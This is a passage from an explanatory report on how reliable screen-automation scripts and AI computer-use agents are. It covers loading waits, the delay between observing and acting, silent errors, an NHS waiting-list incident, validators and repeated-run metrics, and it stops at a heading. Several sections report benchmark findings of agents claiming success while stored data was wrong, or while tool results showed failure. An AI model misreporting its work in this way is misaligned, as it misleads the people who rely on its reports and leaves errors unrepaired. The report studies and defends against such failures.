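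*WEBSERV* (2025), which presents a browser environment for training agents, replaces the pause with a conditional wait. After each action, the environment delays the next observation until the page has had no unfinished network requests for a set period, such as half a second. If that doesn't happen within a time limit, it returns an explicit error. This is much better than a fixed pause, but the browser may still be drawing the page after the last request finishes, and a page that constantly checks for new messages may never meet the condition.

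Another approach is to let the model decide when to wait. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for an agent based on the model EvoCUA-32B. They warn that programs may take time to start, and suggest waiting and taking another screenshot if, for instance, a Firefox window hasn't opened. This works only if the model can recognise that a screen hasn't finished loading.

Models often misjudge whether a screen is ready. *WaitLens* (2026) describes an app-testing system that uses a vision-language model to make this judgment. The system returned a screenshot too early in 15.64% of interactions. Its failures in Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery app, showed two patterns. In some, the page's layout was complete but its main content was missing. For example, a merchant's header had loaded, but the list of packages and the purchase buttons had not. With no loading symbol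 on the screen, the blank area could pass for intentional empty space. In others, the content looked complete and then changed when newer data arrived.

*WaitLens* suggests telling the model the previous action and the test's goal. A test script needs the same information for a good waiting condition. Nobody can tell from a screenshot alone whether a list of patients is new or old, but anyone who knows that the last search was for 4471 can check.

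Slow screens harm agents' performance in practice. In the interference tests by Wu and colleagues, delays and interruptions harmed it far more than visual interference did.

### The observation-to-action gap

Once a page has loaded, a script is fairly safe from outdated views because it finds the button and clicks it almost in the same instant. An agent has to wait for its model between seeing the screen and acting on it. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this observation-to-action gap from when the harness captured the screenshot to when it delivered the resulting click or keystroke. For Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, including file management, terminal commands and browser use, the mean gap was 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 and a range from 3.18 to 13.23.

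*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports 5 to 15 seconds for a single reasoning step. Ten tasks with one model on one virtual machine are still a small sample, and newer models may well be faster.

Agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 often take several actions based on one screenshot. If an agent issues five clicks this way, the screenshot is most out of date at the last click, and the earlier clicks may themselves have changed the screen.

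People also take time to decide, but they keep watching the screen while they do. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the Forbes homepage loads normally and an agent chooses where to click. An advert then loads over part of that area, so the click can open the advertiser's page instead. A person would usually see the advert appear and avoid it.

How an agent specifies its target also matters. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed between the agent's observation and its action. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved into that position. Agents that referred to an element in the page's structure often avoided this, and if the element had disappeared, the action typically failed instead of hitting a different one. But these agents could still press the intended Buy button after the price had gone up.

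### The chance of a change during a task

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose the screen changes unprompted once in 300 seconds on average, and the changes come at random times that don't depend on what the agent does. The chance of at least one change during a gap of 6.51 seconds is then

p = 1 − exp(−6.51/300) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1% per step. Over a task of 30 steps, the chance that the screen changes during at least one gap is 1 − exp(−30 × 6.51/300), which is about 48%. If every gap were as short as the shortest in Xu's sample, the figure would be 27%, and if every gap were as long as the longest, it would be 73%.

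These figures give the chance that the screen changes, which is higher than the chance of harm. Many changes, such as a message notification in a corner, leave the click landing where the agent intended. If one change in ten moved or covered the target, the chance of at least one such change in 30 steps would be about 6%, and some of those clicks would land harmlessly on empty space.

The 300 seconds is an assumption too. A dental records program might not change for an hour, while a news site changes every few seconds. Real changes also tend to cluster just after the agent opens a page, while content is still loading, so some steps are much riskier than others.

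### Missed, stale, invalidated and late actions

The length of the gap doesn't explain why a particular click failed. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) divide each step into four events: the environment changes (E), an observation becomes available to the agent (O), the agent's decision becomes final (D), and the program receives the action (A). They distinguish four failures, each with its own remedy. The examples in the table are from the imaginary clinic.

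| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | A "record locked" message comes and goes between two screenshots | Keep watching while the model reasons |
| Stale | The agent uses an old view although a newer one is available | A banner moves Save two seconds into six seconds of reasoning | Let new evidence change the pending action |
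| Invalidated | The action is right when the decision becomes final but wrong when the program receives it | The patient list reorders just after the agent commits to a click | Deliver the action faster |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The login session expires before the agent presses Save | Make the whole response faster |

Chen and Wang describe two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it vanished. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent's decision had become final, so delivering the click faster could have helped. In the other, it vanished before that point, but the agent's latest observation still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent observation.

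To study such failures, Chen and Wang built five small tasks. The agent must click a notification before it disappears, click a moving balloon, type a code that expires, click a button that a new banner pushes down the page, or follow a trading signal that can reverse. Each task can run under three conditions:

- **Paused:** the task stands still while the model reasons.
- **Replay:** the agent receives the same changing observations as it would in Live, at the same times, but an action that was right for the initial screen still counts as a success.
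- **Live:** the task moves on while the model reasons, and the action must be right when the program receives it.

A difference between Paused and Replay would mean the changing pictures themselves disturb the agent. A difference between Replay and Live would mean the agent's answer was acceptable for the screen the agent started from but no longer worked by the time the answer arrived.

One agent, which plans an action and then locates its target separately, succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. It received the same evidence on the same schedule in both conditions, so weak reasoning can't account for the drop. Chen and Wang don't say which task produced these figures, and they designed all five tasks to become harder with delay, so the 29% doesn't indicate how often agents fail in ordinary office work. The drop shows how much a test can overstate an agent's reliability if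 the screen waits for the agent. OSWorld's screens keep running while the model reasons, but according to Chen and Wang, its scoring doesn't penalise late actions.

#### The moving balloon

The balloon task shows the effect of an outdated view most clearly. With the balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, the model Qwen3.8-27B hit it in every Paused and Replay trial. In every Live trial, its clicks met the deadline but missed because they landed where the balloon had been.

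Chen and Wang then kept the model call and all the timings the same and changed only the click position, taking it from the latest observation before the decision became final. At speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, success rose from 0% to 100%, because the model had already chosen the right action and only its coordinates were out of date.

The obvious alternative is to run the model again on a new screenshot. Chen and Wang compared the options, with these numbers of successes in 100 trials:

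| What changes during the model's reasoning | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stays there | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A new code replaces the old one | 0 | 98 | 100 |
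| A banner pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the balloon kept moving, the extra call often took too long, and at 2 pixels per second it reduced the number of successes from 100 to zero. A second call added as much as 6.1 seconds, whereas updating the position or code took about a thousandth of a second.

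These updates are less general than the scores suggest, because Chen and Wang gave their controller a specific update for each task, such as following the balloon or rereading the code. An agent in an unfamiliar program would have to work out for itself which details to refresh. Refreshing details also doesn't help when the decision itself is no longer right. If the trading signal switches from buy to sell, or a colleague locks patient 4471's record, the agent has to decide again.

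Making the agent faster helps it meet deadlines but may remove useful checks. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chen and Wang's controller cut total response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing agent program. Agent S3 spent about 74% of its time writing out checks, screen analysis, plans and descriptions of actions, most of which the new controller skips. Some of those checks may be worth a few extra seconds before a click that can't be undone.

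### Checking the screen again just before the click

A more general defence is to check the screen again immediately before acting. In Xu's version, once the model has chosen a click, the harness takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. It closely compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the click position, then checks whether more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably. It also checks the list of open windows for new ones whose titles contain words such as "alert" or "warning". If any check finds a difference, the harness cancels the click.

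All this takes less than 0.1 seconds, so it adds little to a gap of several seconds. The check should catch a button that has moved, a window that now covers it, and most pop-ups elsewhere on the screen. But a new chat message could also be enough to cancel a click, because 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen is an area only about 64 pixels square. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials on an undisturbed Ubuntu desktop, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, and most office desktops are busier.

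Jiang and colleagues built a similar check inside the browser. From the moment the agent observes the page, monitors record changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If they have recorded any changes by the time the agent is about to act, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. In ten runs of each of 14 test cases, the check prevented every failure they were testing for and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the model in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference.

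Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action. In the simple model with one change every 300 seconds, if the check catches every change before that gap, the chance of an undetected change over 30 steps falls from 48% to about 1.3%.

In practice, neither check catches everything. The table shows what each would probably do about some ordinary changes, given how it works.

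| Change during the gap | Comparing screenshots | Monitoring the page |
|---|---|---|
| A banner moves the target button | Cancels the click | Cancels the click |
| Another program's window covers the button | Cancels the click | Misses it |
| A small price changes far from the click | May miss it | Cancels the click |
| An advert refreshes elsewhere on the page | Cancels the click needlessly | Cancels the click needlessly |
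| A colleague edits the stored record, but the page doesn't refresh | Misses it | Misses it |

After a needless cancellation, the agent has to look and reason again, which takes several more seconds, and the screen may change again in that time. An agent with a strict check might never get to click on a page with constantly refreshing adverts. In a patient records program whose screen seldom changes, cancellations should be rare, and each would do far less harm than entering a phone number in the wrong patient's record.

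Comparing screenshots can't reveal a change that isn't visible. A page's code can change what a button does without changing how it looks, and Xu's check caught almost none of these changes. Monitoring the page can catch some of them, which also matters for hostile changes to the screen. But if a colleague has edited patient 4471's stored record since the agent opened the form, and the page hasn't refreshed, the browser contains no sign of the edit. The records program would have to catch it, for example by refusing to save a form if the stored record has changed since the form was opened.

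Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. An agent would send its click with a condition, such as the identity and position of the target element, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. This would remove even the last 0.13 seconds for any change the condition covers.

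## Silent errors: when a run reports success and the result is wrong

A silent error is a wrong or missing result that raises no alarm, often because the run reports success. A loud failure stops the run or produces an error message, so somebody knows there is something to fix. The phone-number script fails loudly if it can't find the Save button and halts. It makes a silent error if it acts too early, saves patient 4471's number in patient 4470's record and logs "completed". The clinic may not find out until it rings the wrong person.

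Silent errors can take several overlapping forms. A misclick lands on the wrong element, such as Cancel instead of Save. A wrong value is incorrect data entered in the intended field, perhaps because the program cut off the last digit. An omission is something that should have happened but didn't. For example, the script reads only the first page of the day's requests and misses patient 4471 on the second. Half-finished work is a task that stops partway. The script might update the patient's record, then lose its session before it updates the separate list that the reminder service uses.

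A misclick is an action and the other three are results, so a misclick can cause any of them. For example, clicking Cancel instead of Save closes the form in much the same way but causes an omission. A clinic that checks its records afterwards can find wrong results but usually can't tell which ones a misclick caused.

Omissions are probably the hardest silent errors to notice, because they leave no wrong record to find. Good writing can make them even harder to notice. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents on stored results, describes a run in which the model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a high-quality briefing on a company's competitors. The run still failed because the model described the intended actions in a file but didn't make the lasting changes the task required.

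### Why a delivered click proves so little

When a script clicks by coordinate, the operating system sends the click to whichever window is on top at that position. If the script checks only that the operating system accepted the click, it logs the same line whether the click saved a number, cancelled a form or landed on empty space. Selenium raises an error when another element covers the target, but a successful Selenium click doesn't show that the program stored anything either.

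Agent harnesses have the same weakness. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent program. A user asked it to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The program shrank its main window but kept a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. The agent typed the message correctly, then clicked where it saw the Send button. The click went to the status window instead, and the message was never sent.

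In the web agent Skyvern, one helper function performs an action on the page and returns "completed" without checking the page again. A program named gemini-browser reported a file as saved without writing it. Clevrr-Computer gives its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. On a screen 2560 pixels wide, a model that relied on that figure could misjudge a button's position by hundreds of pixels. A better model wouldn't necessarily prevent these errors, because the faults are in the code around it.

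Shao and colleagues collected 335 confirmed failures from 40 such applications. Of these failures, 86.6% involved incorrect behaviour, and 119 (36%) did so without any signal that would stop the run. The researchers started with about 2,000 problem reports from users and developers, confirmed 99 defects, and then looked for each defect in the other 39 applications. The 335 are therefore defects in particular programs. Some may cause trouble daily and others almost never, so the 36% doesn't measure how many failed runs are silent.

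#### False matches in image search

Image matching can also click the wrong place without raising an error. The tool picks the best-scoring region above a threshold, which has to be below 100% because fonts and shading differ slightly between computers. If the threshold is too low, the tool can click Delete instead of Save.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the share of pixels that match. A button 80 pixels wide and 24 high contains 1,920 pixels, and the Save and Delete buttons might differ in only 250 of them. Delete would then score 87% when compared with the image of Save. While Save is visible, the tool still picks it because it scores higher. But if a pop-up covers Save and the threshold is 80%, Delete becomes the best match, and the tool reports that it has found Save.

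A threshold of 95% would prevent this mistake, but it would also halt more runs whenever a font changes. No threshold can separate two buttons that look identical. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual screen controls, includes a page with neighbouring tables for invoices, orders and payouts. The agent must filter the invoices table and press that table's own Apply button. If the other tables' Apply buttons look the same, an image of the right button will match them perfectly too.

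#### Reading the result back

A developer can add a step that reads the phone number back after saving it. This catches a cancelled form or a missing digit, but it may not catch the wrong patient. If the script opened patient 4470's record instead of 4471's and rereads the phone field there, it finds the number it typed and the check passes. To catch this error, the check has to look up the record again, for instance by starting a new search for 4471 or querying the database directly.

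### What RPA owners count

There is very little systematic data on silent misclicks in RPA. Robot owners tend to publish hours saved, cases processed and exceptions, in which a robot stops normal processing of a case and reports why. None of these figures would get worse if a robot clicked the wrong button and carried on.

The Health Informatics Service (2025), an IT service in the NHS, gives typical figures for a robot that moves new referrals into a hospital's patient record system. The robot handles an average of 250 referrals a day, with an "exception (failure) rate" below 2%, so about 245 or more go through without an exception. If the robot filed one in 500 of those under the wrong patient, there would be a misfiled referral roughly every two days, and the published failure rate wouldn't change.

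To measure silent errors, an owner would have to compare a sample of completed cases with the original documents. Some owners probably do, but published results are hard to find. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *RPA in the NHS* (2022) lists auditability among the benefits of robots, because they record everything they do and staff can inspect any transaction afterwards. Such a record helps staff find a wrong value if it includes what the robot typed, but it doesn't help much with a case the robot never picked up.

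### The missing patients at Barking, Havering and Redbridge

In April 2022, Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust (BHRUT) in east London found that about 1,800 patients had dropped off one of its waiting lists before anyone had seen them. The Barking and Dagenham Post reported later that year that neither the trust nor the patients' GPs had known. Internal reports the newspaper obtained through a Freedom of Information request, including minutes of the working group that investigated, linked the failure to an RPA robot.

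The trust's chief executive, Matthew Trainer, disclosed the problem on 26 April in *Stakeholder update from Chief Executive Matthew Trainer* (2022). The patients were waiting for routine appointments in gynaecology, neurology, neurosurgery and ophthalmology. Putting them back on the trust's waiting list raised the total from 61,400 to 63,200. About 600 of them had been waiting for more than a year, and about 200 of those for more than two years. Trainer called the problem a "computer error". Neither his update nor BHRUT's *Chief Executive's Board report* (2022) for May mentioned a robot.

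#### The deletion rule and the robot

The details suggest that two separate mechanisms were involved and that the robotic program probably didn't remove the patients, although the *Post*'s opening sentence says it did.

GPs in England refer patients to hospitals through a national booking system, the NHS e-Referral Service. When a hospital has no free appointment, the referral goes onto a worklist, and its staff have to arrange the appointment themselves. According to NHS Digital's *Appointment slot issues within the NHS e-Referral Service (managing and minimising)*, the system removes a referral from this worklist after 180 days if nobody acts on it, and patients on the worklist don't automatically appear on the hospital's own tracking list.

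The robot transferred patients between the national and local lists. The 180-day rule did little harm when the robot had copied a patient across, because the hospital still had the patient on its own list, but if the robot missed a patient, the rule eventually removed the only entry that staff were likely to see. The *Post* doesn't set out this sequence step by step, but it is the most natural way to combine its account with NHS Digital's guidance. On this reading, the robot's error was leaving patients out, and nothing in the published account suggests a misclick.

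The rule can lose patients even when no robot is involved. More than 200 patients dropped off the trust's list in the same way in April 2019. An undated article by the trust (BHRUT), *Robotics automation hailed a "game changer" for Outpatients department*, describes a robot introduced during the pandemic as the trust's first, so the 2019 removals apparently happened before it had any robots. In 2022, HSJ, a health policy magazine, also reported a warning from the Royal College of General Practitioners that patients risked "simply disappearing" from lists wherever hospitals managed these referrals badly.

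After the 2019 incident, the trust added a "robotic process", overseen by one person, that moved deleted patients back onto the right list. The national rule stayed in place. According to the minutes, NHS Digital had known about the automatic deletions since at least 2017 and had "no plans" to change the rule. Patients' places on the list therefore depended on a second automation, which could also fail unnoticed.

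#### The reported causes

The minutes list several possible causes but no agreed one. Blue Prism, which supplied the robot, found a "caching issue" that used up the robots' memory. The national and local lists had changed, but nobody had updated the robot to match. A staff member suggested that rebranding the trust's internal computer system from Medway to Careflow might have had a major effect. If so, interface drift may have contributed.

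The trust also had no head of RPA at the time, because the previous one had moved to another role, and its RPA steering group no longer existed. One member of staff told the working group that monitoring had "slackened due to lack of resource in the past few months". There seems to have been hardly anyone left to supervise the robots, though supervision of robots and agents has failed in other ways elsewhere.

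The vacancy can't easily explain the oldest cases, though. Anyone who had waited more than two years by late April 2022 must have been referred in April 2020 or earlier. If nobody acted on that referral, it would have left the worklist by about October 2020, some 18 months before the trust found the problem. Some of these patients may have dropped off later, because deferring a referral again restarts the 180 days. Monitoring that slackened a few months before the discovery doesn't account for the whole 18 months. Either the earlier monitoring also missed these patients, or it didn't cover them.

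The *Post* doesn't say whether the robot logged any errors when its memory ran out. It may have, in which case the failure appeared only in a log that nobody was reading.

#### A check that could have found them

The trust's article about its first robot measures success by volume, reporting that the robot processed more than 2,300 referrals in two weeks and saved over 200 hours of staff time. Those figures can look excellent even if the robot misses other referrals, because they don't include the misses.

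Comparing records would have been more useful. NHS Digital's *Appointment slot issue data extract* explains how to do this with monthly data files from the referral service. An analyst lists every referral sent to the hospital because no appointment was available, then removes those with a later booking, cancellation or other qualifying action. Any referral still listed after 180 days has dropped off the worklist without anyone dealing with it. The method may also flag a few referrals that are still on a worklist, because the files can't exactly reproduce the system's behaviour. The worked example is set in September 2019, so the files evidently existed well before the trust found its missing patients.

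This comparison works even if the robot's log is empty or wrong, because it starts from the referrals that GPs sent. A weekly file of referrals past the 180-day limit now makes the comparison easier.

After the trust found the patients and put on extra clinics and overtime, the number waiting more than two years fell from 218 to three in about two months, and those three had chosen to delay, according to BHRUT's *'Amazing teamwork' sees patients with longest wait times reduce*. The trust also began reviewing whether the delays had harmed anyone. BHRUT's July board report gives the recovery figures but no findings from those reviews.

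### Four possible outcomes of an agent's run

*LegacyWorld*, a benchmark by Reintjes and colleagues, compares records in this way after every run. It has 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental records, payroll and a calculator, and outside experts checked 18 of them for realism. The benchmark pairs what the agent reported with what the stored data shows, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples here use patient 4471.

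| Agent's report | Stored data acceptable | Stored data or answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Valid success: the new number is in the right record | Invalid success: the new number is in patient 4470's record |
| Failure, stop or timeout | Valid failure: nothing has changed | Invalid failure: the old number is gone and the field is empty |

Silent errors are invalid successes, in which a run reports success but the result is wrong. After a valid failure, somebody has to do the task again, but there is nothing to repair.

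Reintjes and colleagues use "atomicity" to mean the share of runs that end in either a valid success or a valid failure. The word comes from databases, where an atomic transaction happens completely or not at all. If the power fails halfway through a bank transfer, the database restores both accounts to their earlier balances. Tasks done through a screen seldom have this protection. Each click on Save may be a separate, complete transaction, and nothing in the database records that the task needed three of them.

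#### The results

The researchers ran six agents on each task twice, once with step-by-step instructions written by experts and once with step-by-step instructions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced from a video of an expert doing the task. Every run started on a fresh virtual machine with a limit of 15 minutes, and the agent could stop safely if the screen didn't look as expected. The table gives the number of runs with the expert instructions, calculated from the paper's percentages.

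| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Reported successes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
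| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

The last column shows the share of each agent's success messages that were false, so it is the most useful column for somebody who has just read one. Opus 4.6 left wrong data or gave a wrong answer in 3 of its 28 runs (10.7%). It reported success in only 25 runs, including those 3, so 12% of its success messages were false. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 40%.

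Across all six agents, 24 runs ended with an invalid result. The agent reported success in 19 of them, so an owner who investigated only the reported failures would have found the other five.

In one of the invalid successes, an agent had to add a new patient to the dental program DSWin. It reported success and returned a plausible-looking record with the patient's personal and insurance details, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Reintjes and colleagues don't say where the wrong number came from, but it has seven digits instead of ten, so it wasn't a simple typing slip. A receptionist would have little reason to doubt the number until an insurer rejected a claim.

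GPT-5.4 scored 100% on atomicity because it left no damage, but it completed only one of 28 tasks (3.6%). An agent that took no actions would also score 100%. Reintjes and colleagues describe this as conservative behaviour, which may be too generous. The model failed nearly all the tasks, which include adding two numbers in a calculator and saving a file in Notepad, so it may simply have worked badly with this harness.

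With instructions made from videos, valid successes across the six agents fell from 78 to 53, mostly because the agents stopped or ran out of time more often. Invalid successes stayed at 19, so the share of success messages that were false rose from 20% to 26%. For Kimi K2.5, 9 out of 16 success messages were false. Atomicity hardly changed, so an owner who watched only that measure would have missed these shifts.

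#### How much weight the figures can bear

The sample is small. Each agent tried each task once with each set of instructions, and 3 wrong out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. Kimi's 8 out of 20 is compatible with 19% to 64%. Kimi was probably less trustworthy than Opus on these tasks, but a clinic couldn't learn much about its own error rate from the exact percentages. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the six.

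In some tasks, the agent only has to look something up, and a wrong patient number in its answer counts as an invalid success even if the database is unchanged.

Agents that don't work from screenshots also report success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among the agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. This percentage has a different base from the 12% and 40% above, because it is a share of failures and not of success messages. Counted the same way, 19 of the 37 unsuccessful runs by the three Claude models and Kimi with expert instructions ended in a false claim, or 51%. (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always stopped without claiming success.)

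A silent error is easier to catch when the agent had evidence of it. *HINTBench* (2026) uses the term "state false report" for cases where a tool returns a failure or partial result and the agent reports success anyway. In one of its examples, three files upload and two fail, and the agent says all five uploaded. A supervisor could catch that by comparing the agent's message with its log. With the DSWin insurance number, the log might contain nothing suspicious, and only the database would show the error.

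### Building a state validator

A state validator is a check, independent of the automation's own report, that compares stored data before and after a run with what should have changed. For the phone task, building and using one involves five steps:

1. Write down the permitted changes. The phone field in record 4471 may change from the old number to the new one, and the program may update the record's "last edited" time.
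2. Copy the patient database before the run, and list any other files that matter.
3. Copy them again when the run ends, including after a stop or timeout.
4. List every difference between the copies.
5. Accept the run only if the intended change is there and every other difference is on the permitted list.

The check in step 5 detects all four kinds of silent error without a record of where the agent clicked. If the script saved the number in patient 4470's record, the list of differences contains a forbidden change and lacks the required one. If the script pressed Cancel, the list is empty.

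Step 1 takes the most thought. Office programs often write to several tables when a user saves a form, so a validator that forbids all of those changes will reject correct runs. But if it permits too much, wrong runs will pass. In *LegacyWorld*, the main check for exporting a PDF report is that the PDF exists. If that were the only check, a PDF of the wrong report could pass.

Test designers can reduce this risk by listing likely wrong results in advance. *ComponentBench* does so for near misses, such as filtering the orders table instead of the invoices table. Its checks also require the agent to have pressed Apply or Save where the task needs it, since a form can look right on screen before the program has stored anything. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, looks for errors such as duplicate support tickets, refunds for ineligible orders and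 insurance changes with the wrong start date.

#### What a validator misses

A validator can catch only errors that show up in the data it monitors. If an agent emails a patient's details to the wrong address, a comparison of the patient database won't show it. The comparison also won't show that the agent read another patient's record, because reading usually leaves the stored data unchanged. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also judges the agent's final message in 30 of its cases, because the database can't show whether the agent told the customer what it was supposed to.

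The validator also doesn't check whether the instruction is correct. If the receptionist wrote down the wrong phone number, the agent can enter it as written and pass.

Timing can mislead a validator as well. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a fault in a business program's database. In a modified version, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs on that version, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. Each time, it had tested its repair, and the test had succeeded in the short interval before the fault came back. The benchmark's outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. A clinic could have a similar problem if an overnight synchronisation replaced a patient's new phone number with the old one. A validator would catch the error only if it ran after the synchronisation.

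Live systems are harder to check than test machines. Nobody else was using the virtual machines in *LegacyWorld*, so any unexpected difference came from the agent's run. In a working clinic, several receptionists might edit records during the same ten minutes, and the comparison would include their changes too. Giving the agent its own username helps if the program records who made each change.

Benchmark designers also know the right answer beforehand. For a phone number, the clinic does too, because the number is in the request. For a task such as finding every overcharged invoice, somebody would have to do the work again to know what the database should contain. *StateAct* (2026) assigns the check to a second AI agent. When the first agent says it has finished, the second receives only the original instruction and access to the machine, without the first agent's messages or reasoning.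 It must find the stored result itself and rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the first agent created. This keeps a persuasive but false account from influencing the check, though the second agent can still misunderstand the task or overlook an error.

Most validators also run after the changes have been made. They can detect that the old phone number is gone and the new one is missing, but someone still has to restore the record, ideally before anyone runs the task again on the half-finished work.

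## Repeatability and retries: why one success does not predict the next

Repeatability is the extent to which an automation gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An average success rate doesn't measure it. Suppose a clinic tries two agents on ten tasks, ten times each, and each agent succeeds in 70 of its 100 runs. The erratic agent succeeds seven times out of ten at every task. The consistent agent always succeeds at seven tasks and always fails at three. The clinic can give the consistent agent the seven tasks it handles and leave the rest to staff. The erratic agent may fail on any run of any task, so somebody has to check every run.

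*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent's route and costs, as well as its outcomes, stay similar from run to run. An agent that reaches the right result by different clicks each time is harder to audit than a script.

### Two ways to score repeated runs

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass^k is the probability that k repeated runs of the same task all succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. To estimate either, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then average these quantities over all tasks:

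pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. If a task succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these combinations, so pass^3 is 29%. All three failed in only one, so pass@3 is 99%.

The two imaginary agents look very different over ten runs, even though their averages are equal. The table assumes that runs are independent.

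| Agent | Average success | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: every task succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | over 99.99% | 2.8% |
| Consistent: 70% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the score never falls as k increases. On desktop tasks from *DeskCraft* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 28.7% with one attempt and 45.6% with six, although the agent hadn't changed. This measure makes sense for a programmer who can have an agent write the same function six times, test each version and keep one that works. It makes much less sense when an agent edits patient records for a clinic, because the clinic can't let it make the same edit six times and keep the best result.

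A successful demonstration is weak evidence of repeatability. By the usual 95% standard, one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and ten successes in a row with a rate as low as 74%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes.

### Small error rates over long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the chance of a successful run is

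0.999^318 ≈ 0.73,

or about 73%. For a 30-call task it is 97%. Ten of the longer runs in a row would all succeed only about 4% of the time. To succeed in 90% of the longer runs, the agent could make only about one error in every 3,000 calls.

These assumptions are probably too harsh. An agent that misses a button can often see that nothing happened and click again, and many errors, such as scrolling too far, do no harm. Errors may also cluster in a few bad runs, leaving more runs free of them. But the agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors, so an owner shouldn't count on agents to recover from their mistakes.

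### How testers handle flaky tests

Software testers have long dealt with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Their usual first response is to run the test again. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's testing system reran a failing test ten times on the same version of the code and labelled it flaky if it passed even once.

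Labeling a failed test flaky if any of ten reruns passes works like pass@k, because one pass can outweigh ten failures. This rule is reasonable when the test itself causes the failure, but programs can also have intermittent faults. Suppose a program loses a newly saved phone number 30% of the time. All ten reruns would fail in only about 6 cases in a million, so the rule would almost certainly label the test flaky. Even if the program lost the number 80% of the time, at least one rerun would pass in 89% of cases.

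According to figures that Luo and colleagues obtained from a contact at Google, the company's system recorded an average of 1.6 million test failures a day over 15 months. Flaky tests caused about 73,000 of them, or 4.56%. These figures are more than a decade old, but they show why it is risky to dismiss a failure as noise, since more than 95% of the failures had some other cause.

Testers can also quarantine a flaky test by removing it from the set that has to pass before a release. This makes the remaining results easier to trust, but nobody is checking what the quarantined test covered. Luo and colleagues found developers reluctant to exclude tests for this reason. They also point out that a developer who always ignores a test's failures has in effect removed it.

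Fixing the cause takes more work, and sometimes reveals that the test was right. Luo and colleagues examined 201 changes that probably fixed flaky tests in projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software. About 24% of the fixes changed the program being tested, and 94% of those corrected a real fault in it. In more than a fifth of the cases, then, the "unreliable" test had been failing partly because of a real fault. (The sample includes only tests that somebody took the trouble to fix, so the share among all flaky tests may be different.)

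An owner who restarts a failed agent until it succeeds runs the same risk. If the monthly report includes only the last attempt, the owner also loses the record of how often the agent fails.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on the tasks in OSWorld. It solved about 78% of them at least once and about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% in some runs but not others.

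This agent falls between the two in the clinic example. In a separate set of three runs per task, 57.6% of its runs succeeded. If it had had a 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 0.4% of tasks ten times in a row. It actually solved 36%, which means it could do many tasks reliably. An owner can find some of those tasks by testing repeatedly, though a task that passes ten times may still fail on the eleventh run.

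#### Removing the model's randomness

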